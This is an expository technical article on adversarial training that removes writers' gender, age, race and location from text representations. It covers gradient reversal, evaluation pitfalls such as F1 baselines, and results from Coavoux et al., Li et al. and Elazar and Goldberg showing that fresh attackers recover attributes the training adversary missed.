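# Adversarial training against attribute leakage in text representations: CAPE and its limits

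## How a text representation reveals its writer, and how adversarial training tries to prevent it

A text encoder is the part of a language-processing model that turns a passage of writing into a fixed-length list of numbers, called a representation or embedding. Later steps, such as search, sorting or scoring, use this list in place of the text. Passages with similar content get similar numbers, which makes representations useful. But people of different ages, genders and regions write a little differently, and the numbers can reflect those differences too.

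Adversarial training against attribute leakage tries to make an encoder keep the content of a text and remove traces of its writer. During training, a second model guesses some fact about the writer from the representation, and the training procedure adjusts the encoder so that the guess fails. *CAPE* (Context-Aware Private Embeddings; Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia, 2021) combines this with random noise meant to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can depend on the particular text behind it.

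### From a review to a vector

Suppose a customer reviews an online shop on a phone. The phone runs the encoder, which turns the review into perhaps 64 numbers, and sends only those numbers to a server. A small classifier on the server then predicts how many stars the customer gave. This prediction is the main task, which is what the numbers are meant for. Sending only the numbers seems to protect the customer's privacy, because the words never leave the phone.

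Suppose that someone with access to the server also has a few thousand vectors from reviewers who stated their gender. That person can train an ordinary classifier to predict gender from a vector, then run it on the vector of every customer who did not state a gender. Gender is the sensitive attribute here, a fact about the writer that the representation should not reveal.

Coavoux, Narayan and Cohen (2018), in *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text*, studied this arrangement and described two ways private information gets into the vector. Some of it correlates with the main task. If women in the data give higher ratings than men, an encoder trained to predict ratings will also encode gender, and removing gender will reduce accuracy somewhat. The rest is irrelevant to the main task and enters incidentally, so in principle a defender can remove it without reducing accuracy.

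Deleting the obvious words from the text helps, but not enough. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, tested nine embedding models on 24,000 synthetic job applications, balanced between men and women. From the original biographies, which contain names and pronouns, a classifier got the applicant's gender right 97 to 99.5 percent of the time. With names, pronouns and titles gone it still managed 74.5 to 80.2 percent, where guessing gives 50. The highest figure came from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. (The classifier also received a few structured facts about each applicant, such as education and experience, so some of the remaining signal may not come from the text.)

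Information about a writer can leak from a language model's internal state as well as from the vector that an encoder is designed to output. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) took 8,192 numbers, 0.174 percent of a Qwen language model's internal state, for each of the 300 authors in SynthPAI, a corpus of synthetic online comments. It reports that a predictor using only those numbers estimated age with an average error of 6.56 years, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median age.

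### What the outsider holds, and who moves last

A threat model is the set of assumptions a defender makes about an attack. Defenders in this literature assume that an outsider sees the vectors of new texts but not the texts themselves. They want to protect the people who write those new texts, such as a customer posting a review. Whether a model has memorised its training data is a separate problem, with different attacks.

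The outsider may have legitimate access to the vectors. *Vectors Are Not Neutral* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examines a language model that summarises hospital stays. A hospital may restrict access to the clinical notes but still store the vectors computed from them, or pass them to an analyst or auditor under looser rules. Anyone with the vectors who can recover a patient's recorded race from them has learned something the access rules on the notes were meant to protect.

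To train a classifier, the outsider also needs vectors labelled with the true attribute. Coavoux and colleagues point out that anyone who can run the encoder can easily get these from any collection of texts with known authors. Users of a phone app that includes the encoder could do this. Plant and colleagues likewise assume a published language model and labels that may come from a second data source. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, give the outsider only vectors and labels, not the encoder or the original texts.

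Timing matters most, because the outsider starts work only after the defender has finished and released the encoder. Coavoux and colleagues followed this order in their evaluation. They trained the main model, froze it, generated vectors with the frozen encoder, and then trained a new classifier to predict the private attributes from those vectors.

Two different classifiers predict the same attribute. The adversary trains together with the encoder, as part of the defence. The attacker trains afterwards on the finished encoder's vectors, and the encoder is not updated against it. Even with the same architecture, the two can behave differently, because the encoder was trained only against the adversary. A low score for the adversary is therefore weak evidence of privacy, and Elazar and Goldberg found attackers succeeding where the adversary had failed.

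The attacker's strength is a judgement call. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) gives the attacker the same architecture as the adversary, a network with two layers of 256 and 128 units. Liu and colleagues use both a linear attacker and a small neural network, on the grounds that estimates of leakage depend on the attacker's capacity.

Elazar and Goldberg define an attribute as leaked if someone can train a classifier that predicts it from the representation better than chance, and as guarded if nobody can. No experiment can prove that an attribute is guarded, because none can try every possible classifier. Coavoux and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work, which used a single type of classifier as the attacker. A failed attack shows only that a particular classifier, trained on a particular amount of data, could not predict the attribute, so measured leakage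 is a lower bound on actual leakage.

### Training the encoder against an adversary

Training a classifier means lowering its loss, a number that says how wrong its predictions are. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the right answer, so it is near zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Write M for the loss on the main task and A for the adversary's loss on the sensitive attribute. Three sets of parameters then change at once:

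- The main-task classifier changes to lower M.
- The adversary changes to lower A.
- The encoder changes to lower M − λA.

Because of the minus sign, lowering −λA means raising A, so the encoder moves toward vectors that help the rating classifier and hurt the adversary. The weight λ (lambda) sets how much hurting the adversary counts relative to helping the classifier. At λ = 0, the adversary has no influence on the encoder. The method doesn't specify a value for λ, and experimenters mostly try several. Liu and colleagues, whose 2026 objective is this same formula, tried six between 0 and 0.5.

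The term M also rules out a useless solution. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, note that an encoder trained only against the adversary could output the same vector for every input, which would contain no information about anybody but couldn't be used to predict anything.

There is a practical difficulty. Standard training software computes the slope of one total loss with respect to every parameter, the gradient, and moves every parameter downhill. Here the adversary has to move down the slope of A while the encoder moves up it. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, solved this with a gradient reversal layer, which sits between the encoder and the adversary and has no trainable parameters of its own. One training step runs as follows:

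1. The encoder turns a text into a vector. The rating classifier reads the vector directly. The adversary reads it through the reversal layer, which on the way forward changes nothing.
2. The software computes both losses, M and A, and adds them up.
3. Gradients flow backwards. The gradient of A passes through the adversary in the ordinary way, so the adversary gets better at its guess.
4. At the reversal layer the gradient of A gets multiplied by −λ. The encoder receives this reversed signal along with the ordinary gradient of M, and moves according to their sum.

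In a very small example network, the encoder has one parameter, w = 1, which multiplies an input of 1, so the representation is the single number h = 1. The rating classifier gives "satisfied" the probability σ(1 × h), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The adversary gives "woman" the probability σ(2 × h). The reviewer is a satisfied woman, so the rating classifier gives its correct label a probability of 73.1 percent, and the adversary gives its correct label a probability of 88.1 percent.

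The slopes of M and A with respect to w are −0.269 and −0.238. Both are negative, so a larger w would help both classifiers. With a step size of 0.1 and no adversary, w would rise to 1.027. With λ = 1, the encoder receives −0.269 + 0.238 = −0.031. The two terms almost cancel, so w rises only to 1.003. With λ = 2, the sum is −0.269 + 0.477 = +0.208, and w falls to 0.979.

With both classifiers unchanged, that last step lowers the adversary's probability for the correct gender from 88.1 to 87.6 percent and the rating classifier's probability for the correct answer from 73.1 to 72.7 percent. Meanwhile, the adversary's own update, from 2 to 2.012, raises its probability for the correct gender back to 87.8 percent. Training repeats these updates many thousands of times.

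The example exaggerates the usual conflict because a single number has to serve both purposes. A real representation has dozens or hundreds of numbers, and the encoder can often shift the information about the rating into combinations that are only weakly related to gender. But when the attribute and the task label are correlated in the data, the conflict remains, and a larger λ reduces accuracy.

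Ideally, training ends when the representation gives the adversary no information about the attribute. If the attribute is split evenly between two classes, the adversary then gives each a probability of one half, and its loss, A, is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.693. A higher loss is no better for privacy, because if the adversary were wrong every time, anyone could recover the attribute by reversing its answers.

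The adversary and the encoder are hard to train in balance. Edwards and Storkey observed that an adversary that is too good gives the encoder only a weak signal, and one that is too poor gives it an uninformative signal. In the toy network, the reversed signal is proportional to the probability that the adversary gives to the wrong answer. That probability was 0.119 in the example, and it shrinks toward zero as the adversary's confidence in the right answer grows. Edwards and Storkey found that it sometimes helped to pause the adversary's updates when its accuracy rose above a threshold such as 90 percent, and to pause the encoder's updates when the adversary's accuracy fell below a threshold such as 60 percent.

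Coavoux and colleagues wrote the encoder's second term differently, rewarding the encoder for the probability that the adversary places on the wrong label. The equation in the CAPE paper has the same form. This version pushes the encoder in the same direction, but in proportion to the probability that the adversary places on the right label, 0.881 in the example, so the push is strongest when the adversary predicts well.

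### Where the method came from, and another method with the same name

Ganin and Lempitsky introduced gradient reversal to make image classifiers trained on one kind of picture, such as synthetic images, work on another, such as photographs. Their adversary predicted which of the two collections a picture came from. Edwards and Storkey, who cite that line of work as their inspiration, had the adversary predict a sensitive variable such as gender or race instead, aiming for fairness and the removal of private information. Plant, Giuffrida and Gkatzia (2022), in *You Are What You Write*, call the move from there to private text representations "a short conceptual step".

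Moving from domain adaptation to privacy changes the mathematics little, but it changes the standard of success a good deal. Domain adaptation is judged by accuracy on images from the new domain, so it does no harm if the representation still reveals some of its origin, as long as the classifier works. When the goal is privacy, any information about the writer that remains in the representation counts as a failure. Elazar and Goldberg remark that earlier work on text, which mostly aimed at transfer between domains or languages, did not directly evaluate how much information someone could still recover.

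The phrase "adversarial training" also has another meaning, and outside this literature it is the more common one. The US standards agency NIST (2025) uses it for adding deliberately altered inputs, with their correct labels, to the training data, so that small malicious changes do not fool the model. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave this its standard form. For each training example, find the small change δ to the input x that raises the model's loss the most, then adjust the model's parameters θ to lower that worst-case loss:

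min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Both methods are called adversarial because they set a minimum against a maximum. The adversary in this formula alters the input so that the model predicts the label y incorrectly. In attribute privacy, the adversary leaves the input alone and uses the representation to predict a second label, one that the main task never uses. A model hardened in the NIST sense may therefore leak its users' gender as much as any other model.

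### What a classifier that knows nothing would score

An attacker's accuracy means little unless we know how common each class is. The baseline is the constant predictor, a classifier that ignores the representation and always predicts the most common class. If that class makes up a share p of the examples, the constant predictor's accuracy is p.

Coavoux and colleagues report this baseline for reviews from Trustpilot, a consumer review site. When unprotected encoders were given only the review text, the best attacker predicted gender with 75.2 percent accuracy in the German reviews and 59.9 percent in the British ones. The German accuracy is higher, but it only matches the baseline, because 75.2 percent of the German reviews came from one gender. In the British reviews the more common gender made up 58.8 percent, so the attacker gained 1.1 points over the baseline. That gain is small, since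 sampling error alone is about 0.6 points either way with 6,080 test reviews.

An attribute can also leak when the attacker scores no better than the baseline. An attacker that always picks the more probable gender will guess the rarer one for a German review only if the vector is more than three times as likely for a writer of that gender as for a writer of the common one (0.752 divided by 0.248). Weaker evidence can shift the odds for every reviewer without changing the accuracy. Elazar and Goldberg, and Liu and colleagues, balance the classes, so that guessing gives 50 percent accuracy with two classes and 20 percent with five, and slight leaks become visible.

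Some papers, CAPE among them, report an F1 score in place of accuracy. F1 looks at one class at a time. It combines precision, the share of the classifier's "yes" answers that are right, with recall, the share of true members of the class that it finds. In terms of counts,

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of correct "yes" answers, FP the number of wrong "yes" answers and FN the number of members missed.

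Take 1,000 British reviews, 588 of them by the common gender, and a constant predictor that names that gender every time. It finds all 588, so TP = 588 and FN = 0, and it wrongly includes the other 412, so FP = 412. Its F1 on the common class is 1,176 / 1,588 = 0.741. In general, with n examples, TP = pn, FP = (1 − p)n and FN = 0, which gives

F1 = 2pn / (2pn + (1 − p)n) = 2p / (1 + p).

This is higher than p unless p is 1, so a classifier that has no information scores higher on F1 than on accuracy. It is also the highest expected F1 such a classifier can get on that class. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* that, without information, answering "yes" to everything maximizes expected F1.

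With more than one class to report, an experimenter usually averages, and there is more than one way to do so. The documentation of scikit-learn's *f1_score*, a widely used function for computing the score, lists several. The "weighted" average counts each class in proportion to its size. The constant predictor never names the other classes, so it scores zero on them, and only the common class contributes, with weight p:

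p × 2p / (1 + p) = 2p² / (1 + p).

The macro average gives every class the same weight, so with two classes it halves the common-class score. The table shows the result of each formula for the two shares from Coavoux and colleagues.

| Constant predictor's score | Formula | British reviews (p = 0.588) | German reviews (p = 0.752) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | p | 0.588 | 0.752 |
| F1 on the common class | 2p / (1 + p) | 0.741 | 0.858 |
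| F1 weighted by class size | 2p² / (1 + p) | 0.435 | 0.646 |
| F1, plain average of two classes | p / (1 + p) | 0.370 | 0.429 |

All four numbers in a column describe the same answers from the same classifier. An attacker's F1 of 0.70 on the British reviews would be below the no-information score if it is the F1 for the common class, and well above it if it is a weighted average. A reader can't tell whether 0.70 is above or below that score without knowing both the class share and the type of average.

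Under the weighted average, random guessing can score higher than the constant predictor. A classifier that ignores the vector and names the more common gender at random in 58.8 percent of cases has an F1 of about 0.588 on that gender and 0.412 on the other. Weighted by class size, these average 0.515, while the constant predictor scores 2p² / (1 + p), or 0.435. A weighted F1 somewhat above the constant predictor's can therefore come from guessing alone.

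## The first adversarially trained text encoders, 2018

In 2018 two groups trained text encoders against an adversary to protect the writers' privacy. Coavoux and colleagues, at the University of Edinburgh, compared three defences and attacked every finished encoder with a newly trained classifier. Li, Baldwin and Cohn, in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, hid up to three attributes at once, but measured privacy with the same adversaries they had used in training. Both groups' scores come from small networks, which large pretrained models have since replaced.

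### An eavesdropper between the device and the server

In the Edinburgh scenario, an eavesdropper reads the representation on its way from a user's device to a server. The server's owner may also be a threat. Coavoux and colleagues give the example of a spam filter whose provider receives only vectors of a user's emails and should not be able to infer the user's contacts from them. Private information therefore includes names in the text as well as facts about the writer, and the experiments covered both.

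Most of the data came from five collections of Trustpilot reviews, one each for Denmark, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. The French collection was the smallest, with about 11,400 reviews, and the Danish the largest, with about 102,700. The main task was to predict the rating on a five-point scale. The private variables were the reviewer's stated gender and age, with age split into two classes, under 35 and over 45. Leaving out the people in between probably made age easier to predict.

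Each collection had two versions, one with only the review text and one with two tokens before each review stating the reviewer's gender and age. Coavoux and colleagues added the tokens because this information can improve rating predictions. Comparing the versions also let them see how much more an attacker recovers when the encoder has gender and age in its input.

The main task for two other kinds of text was to predict the topic. For 6,428 blog posts, the attacker predicted the author's gender and age (under 20 or over 30), with the classes balanced. For news articles from the AG and Deutsche Welle collections, the attacker predicted which of the five most frequently named people appeared in the article.

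The encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word and updates a list of numbers after each word. The final list, between 8 and 128 numbers long, was the representation. A network with one hidden layer of 64 units predicted the rating or topic from it. Coavoux and colleagues kept the encoder with the best main-task accuracy on development data. They then trained the attacker, also with one hidden layer of 64 units, on the representations of the same training texts and kept the version that recovered the most private information.

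Without any defence and with only the review text, gender hardly leaked, and the best attackers beat always guessing the most common class by at most 1.2 points. Age leaked more overall, with margins of 10.5 points in the French reviews, between 5 and 8 in the German, British and Danish ones, and 0.2 in the American ones. But much of the signal never reached the representation. On the Danish reviews, a network trained directly to predict age from the text was 78.0 percent accurate, while the attacker, using the rating encoder's vectors, was 63.4 percent accurate. The gap was much smaller on the blog posts, where the attacker predicted gender with 63.9 percent accuracy, against 65.7 for direct training.

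### Three altered objectives

Coavoux and colleagues call their first defence multidetasking. It is the adversarial training described earlier, with a different second term. Write r for the representation, z for the true private labels and ¬z for their opposites, so that for a woman under 35, ¬z means a man over 45. At each step the adversary changes to make z more probable given r, while the encoder changes to lower

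M − log P(¬z | r),

where M is the main-task loss. Suppose the adversary gives "woman" a probability of 0.8 and "under 35" a probability of 0.6. The second term is then −log 0.2 − log 0.4 = 2.53. If the encoder changes so that both probabilities fall to 0.5, the term drops to 1.39, and it keeps dropping toward zero as the adversary grows confident of the wrong answers. So the objective rewards the encoder for misleading the adversary even past the point of ignorance, and only the adversary's continual retraining works against this.

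Multidetasking assumes that the defender knows which attributes the attacker wants, has labels for them, and can train an adversary that resembles the attacker. The last assumption held here because the adversary and the attacker had the same architecture. Plant and colleagues, who developed CAPE, later credited this work as a guide.

Adversarial generation replaces the attribute classifier with a small language model trained to reconstruct the original text from r, one character at a time. Its loss G is the sum, over all characters, of −log P(character | earlier characters, r). Training updates the language model to lower G and the encoder to lower M − G.

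This defence needs no private labels and no assumption about which attribute the attacker wants. It does assume that a representation that is little help in reconstructing the text will also be little help in guessing the attribute. This is certainly true if r contains no information about the text, but otherwise the training objective only weakly rewards removing any single attribute. Knowing the writer's gender can lower G by at most log 2, or 0.69, on average, while G for a review of a few hundred characters can be in the hundreds, so an encoder can raise G a great deal without removing gender from r.

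Declustering has no adversary. For each training text, the procedure draws a second text at random and compares their representations, r and r′. Let d be the share of private variables on which the two texts differ, so d is 0 for two reviewers of the same gender and age group. The printed objective is

M + 0.1 × (0.5 − d) × ‖r − r′‖²,

where the last factor is the squared distance between the representations. The idea was to penalise the encoder for placing similar writers close together, on the assumption that an attacker succeeds by finding regions where such writers gather. But the printed sign does the opposite. When d is 0, the second term is 0.05 times the squared distance, and training lowers it by pulling the two writers together. The slip may be only in the paper and not in the code, since declustering improved privacy in most of the experiments.

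### What the new attackers recovered

Coavoux and colleagues score privacy on the reviews as 100 minus the attacker's average accuracy on gender and age. The table converts these scores back into accuracies. Each cell gives main-task accuracy, then the attacker's accuracy, both in percent.

| Reviews | Most common class | No defence | Multidetasking | Adversarial generation | Declustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
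| Denmark, text only | 70.4 / 60.0 | 82.3 / 62.7 | 81.7 / 62.1 | 82.2 / 63.0 | 82.1 / 62.8 |
| France, text only | 69.2 / 55.6 | 72.7 / 59.4 | 74.5 / 59.5 | 74.6 / 59.8 | 72.4 / 59.5 |
| Germany, text only | 78.6 / 63.1 | 85.5 / 67.9 | 85.8 / 67.4 | 84.7 / 67.0 | 83.8 / 65.7 |
| UK, text only | 77.1 / 57.8 | 86.9 / 59.9 | 86.7 / 58.9 | 86.9 / 58.7 | 86.9 / 59.9 |
| US, text only | 79.4 / 63.6 | 84.5 / 63.9 | 83.4 / 63.7 | 85.0 / 63.8 | 84.8 / 63.4 |
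| Denmark, gender and age stated | 70.4 / 60.0 | 82.6 / 71.9 | 82.4 / 67.5 | 82.5 / 65.9 | 82.3 / 64.3 |
| France, gender and age stated | 69.2 / 55.6 | 75.1 / 58.9 | 74.3 / 58.2 | 73.7 / 65.3 | 73.6 / 77.1 |
| Germany, gender and age stated | 78.6 / 63.1 | 85.1 / 67.8 | 84.5 / 68.1 | 83.8 / 67.2 | 84.3 / 65.9 |
| UK, gender and age stated | 77.1 / 57.8 | 87.0 / 60.7 | 86.5 / 59.8 | 86.8 / 60.5 | 86.9 / 60.4 |
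| US, gender and age stated | 79.4 / 63.6 | 85.0 / 66.1 | 84.9 / 63.5 | 84.8 / 64.3 | 85.7 / 63.9 |

When the input was text only, little information leaked, and the defences did little to reduce the leak. Multidetasking lowered the attacker's accuracy by at most one point. That drop was in the British reviews, where it was about half the leak. In the French reviews, all three defences slightly raised the attacker's accuracy. Several of these changes are within sampling error, which is about one point either way for the 1,141 French test reviews. Coavoux and colleagues do not report how much the results varied across repeated training runs.

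The defences had more leakage to remove when the input stated gender and age. In the Danish reviews, the attacker scored 11.9 points above the most-common-class rate against the undefended encoder. Declustering cut this margin to 4.3 points and multidetasking cut it to 7.5, and neither lowered main-task accuracy by more than 0.3 points. In the American reviews, multidetasking reduced the attacker's score to the most-common-class rate.

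On the French reviews, by contrast, adversarial generation raised the attacker's accuracy from 58.9 percent without a defense to 65.3 percent, and declustering raised it to 77.1 percent. The declustering term's sign, as printed, would produce such a jump, though the Danish result suggests that the experiments used the intended sign. Coavoux and colleagues note the French exception but do not explain it.

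For the news articles in the next table, the attacker's number is an F-score for detecting the named people.

| Topic data | Most common class | No defence | Multidetasking | Adversarial generation | Declustering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blog posts | 47.8 / 50.2 | 58.3 / 59.2 | 57.5 / 55.8 | 59.4 / 58.3 | 58.1 / 58.0 |
| AG news | 57.8 / not given | 76.5 / 66.3 | 62.0 / 51.8 | 76.7 / 74.1 | 74.0 / 57.7 |
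| Deutsche Welle | 22.1 / not given | 44.3 / 21.7 | 38.6 / 0.0 | 50.2 / 8.6 | 38.9 / 3.3 |

On AG news, multidetasking lowered the attacker's score and main-task accuracy by 14.5 points each, which left the topic classifier only 4.2 points better than always guessing the most common topic. Coavoux and colleagues suspect that the topic and the people named are strongly correlated. An article that names a head of state is probably about politics, so it is hard for an encoder to hide the name and still keep the topic. Adversarial generation preserved main-task accuracy, but on AG news it made the named people easier to detect.

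The score of zero on Deutsche Welle does not prove perfect privacy, because an attacker gets zero if it never correctly reports that a person is present. If each person appears in a minority of articles, an attacker with weak evidence may answer "absent" every time.

Coavoux and colleagues recommend multidetasking in most cases because it is the most stable of the three methods and requires the least computation. They weighted its two terms equally throughout and chose encoders by accuracy alone, so a defender willing to give up more accuracy might get more privacy from the same method.

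### One adversary for each attribute

Li and colleagues wanted encoders that work equally well for different groups of people, as well as privacy. They gave each sensitive attribute its own adversary and trained the encoder, through gradient reversal, to lower

M − λ₁A₁ − λ₂A₂ − … − λₙAₙ,

where Aᵢ is the loss of the adversary for attribute i. They set every λ to 0.001.

Li and colleagues first tested part-of-speech tagging, which labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. On 600 Trustpilot sentences, adversaries for gender and age raised tagging accuracy from 89.9 to 92.0 percent for writers under 35 and from 91.4 to 92.3 percent for those over 45. This reduced the gap between the groups from 1.5 points to 0.3. On African-American Vernacular English, which the tagger had not trained on, average accuracy rose from 71.7 to 77.0 percent. These results show gains in robustness, but they provide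 no evidence about privacy because Li and colleagues report no attribute predictions for this task.

That evidence comes from a second task, predicting Trustpilot ratings with a convolutional network, which scans a text for short runs of words that help predict the rating. The sensitive attributes were age, gender and location. Li and colleagues took 10,000 reviews from each of the same five countries and kept only those in English, so that the language would not reveal the country. The table shows the F1 score for the rating and the accuracy of each attribute classifier, in percent.

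| Encoder trained against | Rating F1 | Age | Gender | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (always the most common class) | not given | 57.8 | 62.3 | 20.0 |
| No adversary | 40.1 | 65.3 | 66.9 | 53.4 |
| Age adversary | 40.1 | 61.1 | 65.6 | 41.0 |
| Gender adversary | 39.9 | 61.8 | 62.9 | 42.7 |
| Location adversary | 40.2 | 62.2 | 66.8 | 22.1 |
| All three | 40.2 | 61.8 | 62.5 | 28.1 |

The rating score barely changed, while accuracy at predicting location fell from 53.4 percent almost to the baseline of always guessing the most common class. Age was harder to hide, and accuracy at predicting it stayed at least 3.3 points above its baseline. Training against age alone lowered location accuracy by 12 points, but training against all three attributes hid location less well than training against location alone.

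Li and colleagues say that they use the adversary itself as the attacker on test data, which makes the comparison uneven. The scores in the row without an adversary come from classifiers that the encoder never trained against, whereas the 22.1 percent for location comes from the classifier that the encoder was trained to defeat. The drop may partly reflect real removal of information and partly the encoder's adjustment to that one classifier. Coavoux and colleagues warned that this procedure risks overestimating privacy, and Elazar and Goldberg made the same criticism.

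The unchanged rating score may not carry over to other settings either. *I Am Not What I Write* (Beigi, Shu and colleagues, 2019) reports a rating accuracy of 71.7 percent for the three-adversary method on Trustpilot reviews, compared with 74.9 percent for an unprotected encoder. The two encoders differed in design, so the adversaries may not account for the whole gap.

### What the evaluations left untested

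The two papers showed that an encoder trained only to predict ratings can encode the writers' age and location, and that adversarial training can lower the score of a classifier that predicts such attributes from the encoder's output. Coavoux and colleagues also showed that part of the reduction can hold against a new attacker. It remained unclear whether the much larger reductions in the Melbourne results would do so.

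Two of the Melbourne authors later ran such a test on different data. In *Diverse Adversaries for Mitigating Bias in Training*, Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021) used tweets labelled as African American or Standard American English, as a stand-in for race, and trained a separate linear attacker to predict the label from the finished representations. The attacker was right 85.6 percent of the time without adversarial training and 84.3 percent with it, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They attributed this partly to using a large pretrained encoder that stayed fixed, so that only two layers on top of it could change. The result shows that the same objective can leave nearly all the leakage in place, but it doesn't refute the 2018 scores, for which the whole network was trainable.

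The Edinburgh attacker was a limited test too, since it had the adversary's architecture and trained on the same texts. Both papers also scored predictions one text at a time, but a customer who posts fifty reviews gives an attacker fifty vectors. An attacker who is right 60 percent of the time on each could do considerably better by combining them, as long as the errors are not all the same. Neither paper measured how much text a new attacker could rebuild from the finished vectors, although Coavoux and colleagues trained a language model to reconstruct texts as part of a defence. Later attackers have rebuilt whole sentences from vectors, as *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) recounts.

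## Elazar and Goldberg, 2018: a new attacker succeeds where the adversary failed

In 2018, Elazar and Goldberg, at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, attacked finished encoders with new classifiers, which Li and colleagues had not done in their work that year. The encoders' own adversaries did no better than chance by the end of training. The new classifiers still predicted the writer's race, gender or age better than chance in all four main experiments.

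### Balanced tweets and an identical attacker

The race experiments used DIAL, a corpus of 59.2 million tweets. The writer's location and the words in each tweet were used to estimate whether it was in African-American or Standard American English. Elazar and Goldberg used the two varieties as stand-ins for Black and white writers and kept only tweets whose estimates had a confidence above 80 percent. Because the words helped determine the label, race is unusually easy to predict from the text in this data.

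They used PAN16 for gender and age, a collection with up to 1,000 tweets from each of 436 Twitter users. Its annotators consulted the users' LinkedIn profiles. Age had two classes, 18 to 34 and 35 or over.

The two main tasks were sentiment prediction, which meant predicting whether a tweet had contained happy or sad emojis, and mention detection, which meant predicting whether it had named another user. The researchers deleted the emojis and names first. Each experiment had at least 160,000 training tweets and 10,000 test tweets, split 50/50 on both the task and the attribute, so guessing scores 50 percent.

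The encoder was a one-layer LSTM that turned each tweet into 300 numbers. The adversary had one hidden layer of 300 units and trained through gradient reversal with λ = 1. The attacker had the same architecture as the adversary and trained on the same tweets. Elazar and Goldberg call this the worst case for an attacker, because the encoder had learned to remove the attribute from those tweets.

In the experiment on sentiment and race, the adversary's accuracy soon fell to about 50 percent and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data, its accuracy was 49.0 percent, but the new attacker reached 56.0 percent on the same test tweets. With 10,000 tweets, sampling error is about one point either way, too small to explain the gap. The table gives accuracies in percent, and "direct training" means a network trained to predict the attribute directly from the text.

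| Main task and attribute | Direct training | Attacker, no adversary | Attacker, after adversarial training | Main task, without and with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 83.9 | 64.5 | 56.0 | 67.4 / 64.7 |
| Mention, race | 83.9 | 71.5 | 63.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| Mention, gender | 67.7 | 60.1 | 58.5 | 77.5 / 75.6 |
| Mention, age | 64.8 | 59.4 | 57.3 | 74.7 / 72.5 |

The adversary cut the leak, measured as points above 50, by more than half in the first row but by only about a sixth for gender. The attacker did even better, at 59.7 percent, in a further test on sentiment and race with 166,000 tweets not used in the adversarial training.

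Elazar and Goldberg also built skewed data, in which one group wrote 80 percent of the tweets in one main-task class and 20 percent of those in the other. Keeping the attribute then helps an encoder with the main task. They trained and tested the attacker on balanced tweets, so it could not score well just by reading the sentiment from the vector. For sentiment and race, training an undefended encoder on skewed data raised the attacker's accuracy from 64.5 to 73.5 percent. Adversarial training brought it down to 60.6 percent.

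### Larger, heavier and more numerous adversaries

Perhaps the adversary was just too weak. Elazar and Goldberg tried giving it up to 8,000 hidden units, while the attacker kept its 300. They also varied λ, and they trained ensembles, in which several adversaries with different random starting weights face the same encoder. With k adversaries, the encoder lowers

M − λ(A₁ + A₂ + … + Aₖ).

Elazar and Goldberg hoped that each adversary would pick up a different trace of the attribute. The table shows the new attacker's accuracy in percent for every setting. The race columns are for sentiment prediction, and the other two are for mention detection.

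| Defence | Race | Gender | Age | Race, skewed data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5 | 60.1 | 59.4 | 73.5 |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 57.3 | 60.6 |
| 500 units | 56.7 | 58.1 | 54.3 | 63.8 |
| 1,000 units | 57.1 | 58.9 | 56.3 | 68.4 |
| 2,000 units | 58.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 | 68.5 |
| 5,000 units | 56.2 | 55.6 | 60.2 | 69.4 |
| 8,000 units | 57.1 | 55.4 | 59.8 | 68.7 |
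| λ = 0.5 | 56.8 | 57.8 | 54.8 | 65.5 |
| λ = 1.5 | 57.4 | 54.9 | 56.8 | 68.2 |
| λ = 2 | 57.3 | 42.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| λ = 3 | 60.2 | 56.4 | 43.7 | 62.0 |
| λ = 5 | training failed | 56.5 | 53.2 | training failed |
| 2 adversaries | 57.4 | 56.4 | 58.8 | 70.8 |
| 3 adversaries | 56.5 | 54.9 | 56.7 | 67.9 |
| 5 adversaries | 54.8 | 54.1 | 55.7 | 58.6 |

A larger adversary helped to hide gender but not race, and with 5,000 or more units it left age easier to predict than the standard adversary did. On the skewed data, every larger adversary and every change of λ that could be trained gave worse results. Using five adversaries was the only change that improved on the single standard adversary in all four columns. It lowered main-task accuracy by a further 0.9 to 5.3 points, and the attacker still scored well above 50 percent.

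Strengthening the adversarial training further also interfered with learning the main task. At λ = 5, sentiment accuracy never rose above 50 percent, although mention detection still worked. With five adversaries, main-task accuracy did not rise above chance until the sixth pass through the data. With ten, the model failed to learn the main task at all. Combining the repairs did not help, nor did periodically restarting the adversary from new random weights, adding hidden layers, or training the adversary for a while before its signal reached the encoder.

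The scores vary erratically from row to row, and since each setting has only one score, some of that variation is probably chance differences between training runs. Picking the lowest score in a column after seeing the attacker's results would therefore overstate how well the defence works.

### Where the remaining signal sat

The encoder consists of a table that stores a vector for each word and an LSTM that combines these vectors. To find out which part leaked, Elazar and Goldberg swapped parts between an undefended encoder and one trained against five adversaries. The attacker scored 59.3 percent on race with the defended LSTM and undefended word table, and 67.8 percent with the undefended LSTM and defended word table, compared with 64.5 percent on the wholly undefended encoder. So most of the leak came through the LSTM. The 67.8 percent score also means that the defended word table still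 contained plenty of information about race, most of which the defended LSTM did not pass on.

Rare words seem to have contributed to the leakage. Elazar and Goldberg repeated the race experiment ten times and picked out the tweets that at least nine of the ten attackers classified correctly. These tweets contained significantly rarer words than tweets on which the attackers split evenly. A rare word gets few updates during adversarial training, perhaps too few to remove what the word reveals about race.

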